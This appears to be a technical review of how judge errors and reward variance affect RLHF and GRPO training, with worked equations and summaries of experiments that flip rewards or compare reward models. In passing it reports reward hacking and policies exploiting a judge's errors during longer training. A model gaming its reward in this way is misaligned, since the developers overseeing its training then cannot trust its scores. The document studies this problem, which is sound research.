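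How much judge errors worsen the endpoint depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference model gives harmful responses 10% of the time and the judge errs on 20% of harmful and harmless responses alike. Solving the equation gives a final harmful rate of about 2.5% with β = 1 and about three in a hundred million with β = 0.1. With a perfect judge, the rate is practically zero in both cases. The theoretical loss at the endpoint is therefore negligible when the penalty is weak, and a real run would stop long before reaching that endpoint.

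In Dr. GRPO, random errors multiply the expected reward signal by J. Multiplying β by J as well restores the original balance between the reward and the KL penalty, and so the original endpoint. But the weaker penalty is a risk if some of the judge's errors turn out to be systematic.

### Signal and noise in the reward variance

Random errors usually raise the reward variance, as with the coin-flip judge earlier. A step in the proofs by El Mansouri and colleagues separates the part that tracks the truth from the rest. If a is the false-positive rate, b the false-negative rate and p the probability of a bad response, then

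$$\text{observed variance} = J^2\,p(1-p) + p\,a(1-a) + (1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

The first term is the true variance multiplied by J². The other two come from the judge's inconsistency on bad responses and on good ones.

Consider a policy that gives harmful responses 10% of the time and a judge that flips 40% of all verdicts at random. A perfect judge would give a reward variance of 0.09. With the flips, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the observed variance rises to 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. J is 0.2, so the part of the variance that reflects harm is 0.2² × 0.09 = 0.0036. By our own arithmetic, about 1.5% of the observed variance is signal and the rest is noise. For the judge with 20% errors in the first section's table, the signal is about 17% of the total.

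The correlation between the observed and true rewards is the square root of the signal's share of the observed variance. In large groups, random errors multiply the expected gradient of standard GRPO by this correlation. When errors flip 40% of the rewards, the gradient is about 12% of what a perfect judge would provide, although the observed variance is 2.7 times as high.

This fits the theorems by Razin and colleagues on slow learning under low variance. If a judge makes fresh random errors on every call, the expected gradient depends on the expected score of each response. The variance of those expected scores, 0.0036, is the variance that limits learning. Reward variance helps only to the extent that it tracks quality. A developer who sees high variance in a training log needs labels for some of the responses to tell how much of it tracks quality.

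### Flipping a whole group and flipping single responses

Judge errors can affect a whole group together or each response separately, and "flipping 10% of rewards" could describe either. Flipping a whole group swaps its 1s and 0s, which leaves the standard deviation unchanged and reverses the sign of every advantage. In the group of seven refusals and one harmful response, each refusal's advantage would change from +0.38 to −0.38, and the harmful response's from −2.65 to +2.65.

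If the judge flips every label in a group with probability e, each response's expected advantage is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times its clean value. At a flip rate of 10%, the expected advantage is 80% of the clean value. A flipped group of eight safe responses gets eight 0s instead of eight 1s, and its advantages are still all zero.

Independent flips also have J = 1 − 2e, so a 10% flip rate again leaves 80% of the expected signal if advantages are not divided by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, and the flips increase it, so about 74% of the signal remains in groups of eight when a tenth of the responses are harmful.

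The two kinds of flip differ most on groups of equally good responses. With 10% independent flips, the judge falsely flags at least one response in 57% of groups of eight safe responses (1 − 0.9⁸). If it flags exactly one, that response gets the same penalty as a real violation. Each of the eight is equally likely to be flagged, so the effect averages to zero over many such groups, but in any one step the policy still makes a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction. DAPO's filter discards only groups with identical rewards, so it keeps these.

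Random judge errors become a bigger problem as the policy improves. If 1% of the policy's responses are harmful, a judge that independently flips each verdict with 10% probability wrongly flags 9.9% of all responses and correctly flags 0.9%, so more than nine in ten of the responses it penalises are safe. Larger batches and smaller steps average out the noise but require more computation.

Real judges probably lie between these two cases, since a judge that misunderstands a prompt may misjudge several responses to it. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that existing noise theories, including that of Rad and colleagues, assume independent errors, and examines that assumption in 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5 models. Correlated errors average out less within a group, so eight verdicts carry less information than they would if their errors were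 independent.

### Correcting rewards with known error rates

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it seems natural to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways of doing so in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their backward correction solves the equation for the expected reward:

$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{\text{observed reward} - \text{false-positive rate}}{J}$$

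With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. An observed reward of 1 becomes about 1.29, and an observed reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. Good responses then have an expected reward of exactly 1, and bad ones exactly 0.

The correction requires both error rates. When J is small, it divides by a small number and greatly amplifies the noise. Cai and colleagues found that it worked well when they underestimated the error rates but got worse when they overestimated them. It also has no effect if standard GRPO then standardises the corrected rewards, because that cancels both the shift and the scaling. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after GRPO's standardisation step.

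In Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the group's standard deviation, the correction multiplies every reward difference by 1/J. If all prompts have the same pair of error rates, this has the same effect as a larger step size and a weaker KL penalty. Adam largely cancels changes in overall scale, so the main remaining effect may be the weaker penalty, which a developer could get by lowering β directly. The correction does not identify which verdicts are wrong or change the signal's share of the variance.

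The forward correction replaces each response's advantage with a weight. The weight is the false-negative rate if the judge scored the response 1, and the false-negative rate minus one if it scored the response 0, so the developer doesn't need to know the false-positive rate. At a false-negative rate of 20%, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. Good responses then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and bad ones have an average weight of −J, so the expected update points in the same direction as under a perfect judge.

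The direction does not depend on the false-negative rate either. Each weight equals the observed reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the expected gradient. A wrong estimate of the false-negative rate therefore affects only the gradient noise, which would explain why Cai and colleagues found the method insensitive to errors in the estimate.

During training, a small language model re-checks some of the responses that a rule-based checker rejected, and the results are used to estimate the checker's false-negative rate. This rate is the share of all good responses that the checker rejects, so the estimate combines the share of rejections overturned with the number of responses accepted. It is inaccurate if the second model is unreliable or if the checker accepts many bad answers. On two models with 1.5 billion parameters, the forward correction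 raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.6 to 33.7 and from 39.7 to 42.5. Letting the second model overturn rejections directly gave 30.1 and 40.1, so its judgments were not especially reliable. The forward correction's gains may come more from replacing GRPO's usual advantages than from an accurate estimate of the error rate.

For standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues add a second step to the backward correction. They subtract the judge's expected noise from the variance of the corrected rewards to estimate the variance a perfect judge would have produced, then divide by the square root of that estimate. To get the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and corrupt half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs. On GSM8K this gives 747 good and 747 bad examples, enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. But corrupted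 answers may be easier or harder to catch than the policy's own mistakes, and a single pair of rates may not fit every prompt.

The variance estimate also fails in small groups with a noisy judge. With a 40% flip rate and groups of eight, the estimate is 1.14 if four responses score 1, 0.70 if five do and −0.64 if six do. The true variance of a reward of 0 or 1 must be between 0 and 0.25, so these estimates and those for every other possible group are impossible. El Mansouri and colleagues replace negative estimates with a small positive constant, which keeps the calculation from failing but does not recover the true variance.

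The paper reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points with real reward models, but one of its comparisons is a reason for caution. Correcting the rewards and then dividing by their standard deviation should leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, as the paper points out. Yet with one reward model, this version scored 72.8% on GSM8K, while uncorrected GRPO scored 76.5%. If the two versions were equivalent in practice too, the 3.7-point gap reflects variation between runs, and it is larger than the 2.6 points that the full correction gained over uncorrected GRPO in the same test.

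*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes S-GRPO, which multiplies each group's standard advantages by a weight. The method assumes that the judge flips good and bad verdicts at the same rate, and the developer chooses the value of that rate. From the rate and the share of responses in the group that received a reward of 1, S-GRPO estimates the true share of good responses. It then uses these figures to calculate the correlation between observed and true rewards. This correlation is the weight, and it minimises the expected squared error of the advantages. Evenly mixed groups get the highest weight, and lopsided groups, where a single flip distorts the advantages most, get less.

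S-GRPO needs only an assumed flip rate, but it is sensitive to that rate and to the assumption that the judge mislabels safe and harmful responses equally often. For the group with seven refusals and one response flagged as harmful, the weight is 0.42 at an assumed flip rate of 10%. At 15%, it is zero, because a judge with that error rate would wrongly flag about one in eight safe responses. Shen and colleagues regard this as a useful filter, which it would be if the judge often flagged safe responses. If the judge rarely does so, the flag is probably correct, and S-GRPO discards the signal from a rare harmful response.

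## Experiments comparing reward models by accuracy and by variance

The theorems show that a policy can improve slowly even when its reward model is accurate, but they rely on artificial reward models. To study real ones, researchers train copies of the same policy on different reward models and check whether accuracy or reward variance better predicts how much the policy improves.

Three 2024 papers, by Ivison and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, found that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a stronger policy. Chen and colleagues called this an "accuracy paradox." Ivison and colleagues, for instance, found that PPO produced about equally good policies with reward models that had quite different benchmark scores. Razin and colleagues then tested whether reward variance could explain these findings.

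### Five trained reward models and a flat one

Human ratings are expensive, so Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they first finetuned on example answers. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with ranked responses. They used 33,135 prompts to train reward models and 8,284 to train the policy.

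Five of the reward models differed only in the source of the response pairs they were trained on. The policy itself generated 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the pairs, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, where other models had written the responses. ArmoRM decided which response in each pair was better. The sixth reward model was a copy of ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the policy's training prompts. It ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly equal scores to different responses to those prompts.

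Before training, each reward model's scores were scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. On this scale, reward variance is roughly the share of total variance that lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts, and the policy can't learn from it.

The training algorithm was RLOO, with two responses per prompt. RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so halving the gap between the two scores halves the update.

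| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Place by ground-truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
| Flat copy of ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |

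The last column ranks the reward models by the gain in ground-truth reward after one "epoch", which in this set-up covers half of the prompts. The ranking is the only one that fits all the rank correlations in the paper. This gain had a Pearson correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy, and −0.507 with accuracy on the UltraFeedback pairs. The best predictor was the average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.940.

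These correlations rest on only six reward models. If the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the variance correlation would run from about 0.07 to 0.98, and the one for on-policy accuracy from about −0.89 to 0.69. But they weren't a random sample, since one was designed to have high accuracy and low reward variance. Accuracy appears harmful only because of that model. Among the five trained reward models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999 with each other, and each has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain, so those five can't show which of the two matters.

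The flat reward model is better evidence that variance has an effect of its own. It was more accurate than every trained reward model but led to less policy improvement than four of them, and its higher accuracy is unlikely to be the reason. It still led to more improvement than the trained reward model with the lowest on-policy accuracy, so accuracy had some effect even in this short run. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would remove most of the flat model's disadvantage.

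In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on ArmoRM, the ground-truth reward model, whose reward variance was only 0.256. The advantage was temporary because, with longer training on an imperfect reward model, the ground-truth reward levels off sooner and can fall through reward hacking. Policies trained on accurate reward models also reached a given ground-truth reward with less drift from the initial policy.

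### Repeats with a smaller policy

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B in several versions, and the correlation between variance and ground-truth gain was much weaker in each. The table gives Pearson correlations with that gain and the flat reward model's rank among the six, calculated as before.

| Version | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance averaged with accuracy | Place of flat model |
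|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, main experiment | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 | 5th |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 | 5th |
| Pythia-1B, finetuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 | 5th |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 | 3rd |
| Pythia-1B, different score scaling | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 | 3rd |

The value 0.834 is the highest of five, and the other four lie between 0.26 and 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy is a more reliable predictor, but it adds quantities with different units, and nothing in the theory suggests weighting them equally.

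The version finetuned on UltraFeedback is the most informative about accuracy because the five trained reward models had similar variances (0.685 to 0.755) but on-policy accuracies ranging from 57% to 70%. Across these five, the rank correlation with ground-truth gain was 0.9 for on-policy accuracy and −0.2 for variance, so accuracy seems to determine the outcome once every reward model has high enough variance. The reward model with no on-policy training pairs had the second-highest variance but the lowest on-policy accuracy, and it produced the smallest gain.

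The reward model trained without on-policy pairs finished last in all five versions. In each version, it was the least accurate of the trained reward models on the policy's own responses but the most accurate on UltraFeedback pairs, so a developer choosing among them by accuracy on that fixed dataset would have picked the worst one.

The last version comes closest to a direct test of variance. It used the same Pythia-1B policy and reward models as the second row, but scaled the scores to give every reward model the same average variance. The flat reward model rose from fifth place to third, as we would expect if its low variance had lowered its rank, though this is a single comparison.

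### Four public reward models

Public reward models differ from one another more than five models trained on the same prompts do. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with each of four public models whose scores varied widely on RewardBench, the most widely used accuracy benchmark for reward models. Each run made one pass over the prompts. The last three columns show the gain in ground-truth reward for policies of about one billion parameters.

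| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | **0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | **0.176** | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | **0.320** | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies, so a developer choosing by variance alone would have picked it each time. Training on it also produced the largest gain in the reward used for training (0.898 for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.484 to 0.743 for the other reward models), but little of this gain appeared in the ground-truth reward. RM-Gemma-2B ranked only 64–68% of the policies' response pairs correctly, compared with 70–76% for the other three reward models.

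The best reward model was different for each policy, as Theorem 3 allows. For Pythia-1B, however, the top two were within one standard deviation of each other across three runs. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average gain for all three policies of about three billion parameters. Its lead was clear for Pythia-2.8B (0.167 against 0.140 for the runner-up) but too small to be meaningful for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (0.099 against 0.096). The experiments support the claim that the best reward model can depend on the policy, but they don't show that it usually does.

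The paper's appendix reports a repeat of the experiment using GRPO on the smaller policies. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was clearly best for Pythia-1B, with a gain of 0.131 against 0.101 for the runner-up. For Llama-3.2-1B, all four gains fell between 0.274 and 0.290, a difference within the noise. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was slightly ahead for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

These GRPO runs sampled only two responses per prompt, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, only the order of the two scores matters, and a wider gap can't speed up training. RM-Gemma-2B still raised its own score the most for all three policies, probably partly because a reward model that spreads responses further apart shows a larger gain for the same change in the policy. The same effect would inflate the main experiment's correlation of 0.982 between variance and the gain in the reward model's own score. It doesn't apply to the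 gain in ground-truth reward.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Builders of reward-model benchmarks have also tested whether benchmark scores predict the quality of trained policies. In one of the first tests, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine popular reward models. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Accuracy on a set of human preferences was the best predictor of the votes, with a correlation of about 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the score gave the most weight to a reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

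With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. The training method is a more important limitation. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. Each reward model scored 16 responses per prompt, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response. DPO uses only the order of the two responses in a pair, so compressing the scores would not change the training. The experiment shows that accuracy matters when training uses only the order of the scores, but it can't test whether variance matters when training also uses the size of the gaps between them.

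The choice of accuracy benchmark made a big difference even there. The nine reward models were among the stronger ones on RewardBench, yet the policies trained with four of them scored slightly below the untrained Llama model. InternLM2-20B-Reward was one of the four, while the smaller InternLM2-7B-Reward produced the third-best policy.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) used policy-gradient training to test a harder successor to RewardBench. On most of the benchmark's prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a 0.87 correlation with performance in best-of-16 sampling. The results were very different for 17 reward models used to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, with PPO. The table groups these 17 by how closely they matched the policy, which averaged 54.1 on the downstream tasks before training.

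| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, decent | 9 | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Matched to the policy, deliberately bad | 3 | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built from a different model | 3 | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

Among the nine decent, matched reward models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score had no visible effect on the policy. The three models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved it. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7. Other accuracy benchmarks showed the same pattern.

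Very low accuracy harms the policy. The worst reward model, which scored 6, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. *RewardBench 2* concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advises developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model, using their own policy as the base, instead of downloading the model.

It's less clear why the three unmatched reward models failed. They came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is closely related to the policy. They were also the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses written by the same initial policy, so they could identify its good responses, at least on the test prompts. They may score typical responses too similarly for the policy to improve quickly, or they may have weaknesses that appear only once training has changed the policy. Measuring reward variance would help to decide between these explanations, but the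 paper does not report it for these runs.

Evidence from a more specialised benchmark is inconclusive. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge responses for individual users, and reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. All of its rank correlations are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, in which case a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

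### A less accurate judge that trained better policies

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a translation is complete. A large language model grades the response on every item, and small programs check the items that code can verify. The reward is a weighted average of the grades.

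On RewardBench this judge did worse than two specialised reward models in most categories, scoring 88.5 on reasoning, for example, compared with 98.1 for Skywork-27B and 97.3 for ArmoRM. Yet it was the only source of feedback that improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five downstream benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests whether a model obeys several constraints at once, its feedback raised the share of fully satisfied requests from 71.4% to 75.3%, while Skywork's lowered it to 69.5%.

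Training with Skywork still produced the better policy for general conversation. That policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.8%, against 36.2% for the policy trained with checklists, and it also scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard. So the checklist judge was better for training a policy to follow detailed instructions, which checklists measure, while RewardBench mostly measures other things. The result is evidence against relying on a general benchmark, but it is weak evidence about variance because these experiments also used DPO.

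One comparison in the paper does bear on how far apart a judge scores good and bad responses. The same large model, grading without a checklist, gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of gibberish in several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. Policies trained on the grades given without a checklist did worse on all five benchmarks. A judge that gives two such responses the same score is inaccurate and also has low variance, so here too it is hard to tell whether accuracy or variance explains the result.

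The checklist judge scored 71.4 on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for Skywork. The paper warns against using the judge as a substitute for safety training.

### A far more accurate checker that helped little

A checker's accuracy is easier to define for tasks with a known answer. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a language model trained to decide whether an answer matches the reference, is far more accurate than Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based program, but that using xVerify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

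A likely reason is that the policy adapted to the weaker checker. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. In the xVerify experiments, policies learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. Many of the errors that lower Math-Verify's accuracy on a fixed test set would then disappear during training. A single comparison of two checkers can't confirm this, and the 0.8-point gain could also be within the variation between runs.

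Larger differences in accuracy do seem to matter. Gupta and Joshi also cite VerifyBench, a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Random errors would not explain the decline if J was above zero. Either the weaker judges' scores contained almost no information about the responses, or the policy learned to exploit the judges' errors.

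### Other tests of reward variance

Few independent studies have measured reward variance on the policy's own responses. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares judges that grade scientific answers against a list of criteria. An 8-billion-parameter judge was highly accurate on a fixed set of responses, but during training it gave nearly identical scores to all the responses within a group. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied scores and trained the best policy.

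This matches the prediction, but the measurement covers only eight groups of four responses per judge, all saved at step 800, when each policy had already been learning from its own judge for a long time. The uniformly high scores may have slowed learning, or they may show that the policy had already learned to score well. Scoring responses from the initial policy with every judge would distinguish these explanations. Scores from a different kind of judge, also with 8 billion parameters, still varied too, but that judge did not train the best policy.

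*p1* (2026) studies a related problem that avoids differences in accuracy between judges. It optimises the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a question. It ran the optimisation separately on each of ten AIME problems, and the training reward improved more on problems where the average reward differed more between system prompts. The relationship was clearly linear. The variance between repeated responses under one system prompt is noise for this purpose, and on AIME it was larger than the variance between system prompts. The total variance of rewards would therefore have been a misleading guide to improvement, as it is for a judge that makes random errors.

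The covariance between score and quality within each prompt accounts for both problems. If training raises the probability of each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average, the policy's average quality initially rises at a rate proportional to this covariance. The covariance is the product of the correlation between score and quality, the standard deviation of the scores, and the standard deviation of the quality. The correlation is zero for a coin-flip judge, the standard deviation of the scores is small for the flat copy of ArmoRM, and the standard deviation of the quality is zero for a policy whose responses are all equally good.

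*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure for comparing a new reward model with the current one. The developer samples about 16 responses from the policy for each of a few hundred prompts, scores them with both reward models, and converts both sets of scores to the scale that training will use. The developer then computes the within-prompt covariance between the change in score and any behaviour of interest, such as a stronger judge's rating of quality. The sign of the covariance predicts whether switching reward models will produce more or less of that behaviour. Predicting the size of the effect requires data from an earlier change to the same training set-up. The forecast stops holding as the policy moves away from its starting point, so the developer takes a fresh sample at later checkpoints.

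## Experiments that flip rewards at random

Real reward models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of errors. To isolate it, researchers take a checker that is almost always right, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, and flip some of its rewards. They then know the error rate and can grade the trained policy with the original checker.

### Mathematics with 40% of rewards flipped

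In an early experiment, published in 2025 in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family, on mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J only 0.2. The policy still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% after training on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta's open family, did much worse, and its training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions.

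Lv and colleagues used PPO, so the arithmetic of GRPO groups doesn't carry over directly.

The Qwen result also needs careful interpretation because the policy scored only about 5% before training. It reached 72% within one short run, so it could probably already do most of the mathematics and had to learn how to set out an answer. In the same paper, rewarding stock reasoning phrases without checking any answers raised its score above 70%. The task is therefore a weak test of how much wrong rewards hurt, because the policy can learn it without correct ones.

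### Flipping whole groups and single responses

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared different ways of flipping rewards. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation. They sampled 16 responses per prompt, clipped the updates and left out the KL penalty.

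The main experiment reversed all the test results for a group of responses together, with a fixed probability (the flip rate) and a new random draw each time the prompt came up. The table gives the average validation score at two late checkpoints, over three to six runs per flip rate. The second column gives the share of the clean advantage that remains on average.

| Groups flipped | Expected signal left | Score | Change in points | 95% interval |
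|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 80% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

Flipping up to 20% of the rewards lowers the score by at most one point, which is less than the 1.1 points that one problem is worth. The loss grows at higher rates, and the score drops sharply from 40%. But the intervals are wide, and at 20% they include a loss of almost three points. They also cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues say that their results don't establish a safe error rate.

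The score falls much less than the signal does, possibly because MBPP is fairly easy for this policy. The score levels off near 0.9, so a policy that learns more slowly has time to reach that level. On a harder task, the same loss of signal could lower the final score.

The effect of flipping rewards also depends on the metric. With 40% of rewards flipped, the best recorded chance that a single program passes all three tests was 0.756, compared with 0.814 under clean rewards. The chance that at least one of 16 programs passes was 0.894 in both cases. So the policy trained on flipped rewards could still find the solutions but produced them less reliably. That loss of reliability would matter for a safety policy, since one harmful response in 16 is already a failure.

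Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of flipping at a rate of 10%. These are the scores at the last common checkpoint:

| What they flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results across a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each test result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

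Randomly flipping the rewards of single responses lowered Qwen's score by about two points and GLM's by about five, while flipping the rewards of whole groups caused no measurable drop. Single flips are expected to do more harm because they change which responses in a group look best. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these differences are rough estimates.

In a small check on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training and 0.600 after training with clean rewards. It scored 0.604 after training with rewards flipped in 5% of groups, and 0.603 with 30%. Each score after training is the peak of a single run with a different algorithm.

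### Improvement without information about correctness

At a 50% flip rate, the test results carry no information about which programs work. The policy's best score at that rate still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 at the start of training, before some runs' scores collapsed.

A second experiment shows this more clearly. For each group, Plesner and colleagues decided at random whether to turn all failures into passes and, separately, whether to turn all passes into failures. With both probabilities at 50%, a quarter of the groups stay intact, a quarter are reversed, and in the remaining half every program gets the same score. On average, the rewards again contain no information about correctness. The policy peaked at 0.781, about 70% of the way from the untrained score to the peak of 0.900 with clean rewards (on a single random seed).

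The likely reason is that the flips didn't affect the penalty for leaving out code. A response with no code block always received −0.25, and the untrained policy often used up its token budget before it wrote any code. Learning to finish in time raises the score a lot, and the policy could learn that from the penalty alone. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better formatting from better programming. Their figures for noise tolerance therefore partly reflect better formatting, which the policy could learn from a reward without noise.

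The same experiment can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm, because swapping the two rates doesn't change the mix of intact, reversed and uninformative groups.

### Positive, zero and negative J

Rad and colleagues varied the two error rates separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on 594 others. They flipped each response's reward independently, sampled groups of eight responses, left out the KL penalty and ran every setting five times. Before training, the policy solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

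| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved | Change from start | Share of clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 | 8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 | |

The direction of change matches the sign of J, as the theory predicts. The policy hardly changed when J was zero, so this is a cleaner test than one where uninformative rewards already produce large gains.

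At J = 0.3, false positives alone left the policy 1.4 points worse than false negatives alone, or about eight problems out of 594. The advantage-gap equation predicts that false positives do more harm when a policy fails most problems. If we assume a 12.8% success rate on every problem, the policy should initially learn faster from the judge with false negatives than from the one with false positives, about 2.3 times as fast with large groups but only about 1.25 times as fast with groups of eight. So the result is plausible, but it isn't strong evidence that false positives are worse in general.

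Rad and colleagues connect the result to their finding that errors eventually shrink faster when there are no false negatives. But that finding concerns policies that have almost stopped failing, and it implies that the judge with false positives should do better, which is the opposite of what they observed. The advantage gap early in training explains the result better.

The policy collapsed surprisingly fast at J = −0.1. Training with a slightly misleading judge destroyed nearly all of the policy's ability in the same number of steps that a moderately informative judge took to add two or three points. Response length may be part of the cause, because a policy may write longer responses as it gets worse, and the training software gave zero to any response that ran past the token limit. Rad and colleagues suggest that this pushed the effective J even lower.

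### Losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points

El Mansouri and colleagues report the largest losses. They flipped individual rewards for five small policies and trained mostly with Dr. GRPO, using groups of five, a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) and no clipping. The false-negative rate was ten percentage points above the false-positive rate in each setting. The table gives the points lost compared with clean training, before any noise correction.

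| Policy and task | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 12.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 5.6 | 5.9 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | | 9.2 | | 14.7 | |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | | 1.8 | | 0.2 | |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | | 12.8 | | 27.4 | |

Four of the five policies lost more as J fell. The fifth, Llama-3.2-3B, lost almost nothing even at J = 0.3, where it did slightly better than at J = 0.7.

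Every figure comes from one random seed, so the clean runs may be as unreliable as the noisy ones. With rewards corrected for known error rates, Llama-3.2-1B scored between 68.5% and 71.0% at the three mildest noise levels, while the clean run scored 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. An unlucky clean run is at least as likely an explanation, because corrected rewards can't contain more information than clean ones. In that case, the losses for this policy are several points larger than the table shows.

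There was one comparison under standard GRPO. Qwen3-0.6B lost 2.7 points on GSM8K with a 20% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate.

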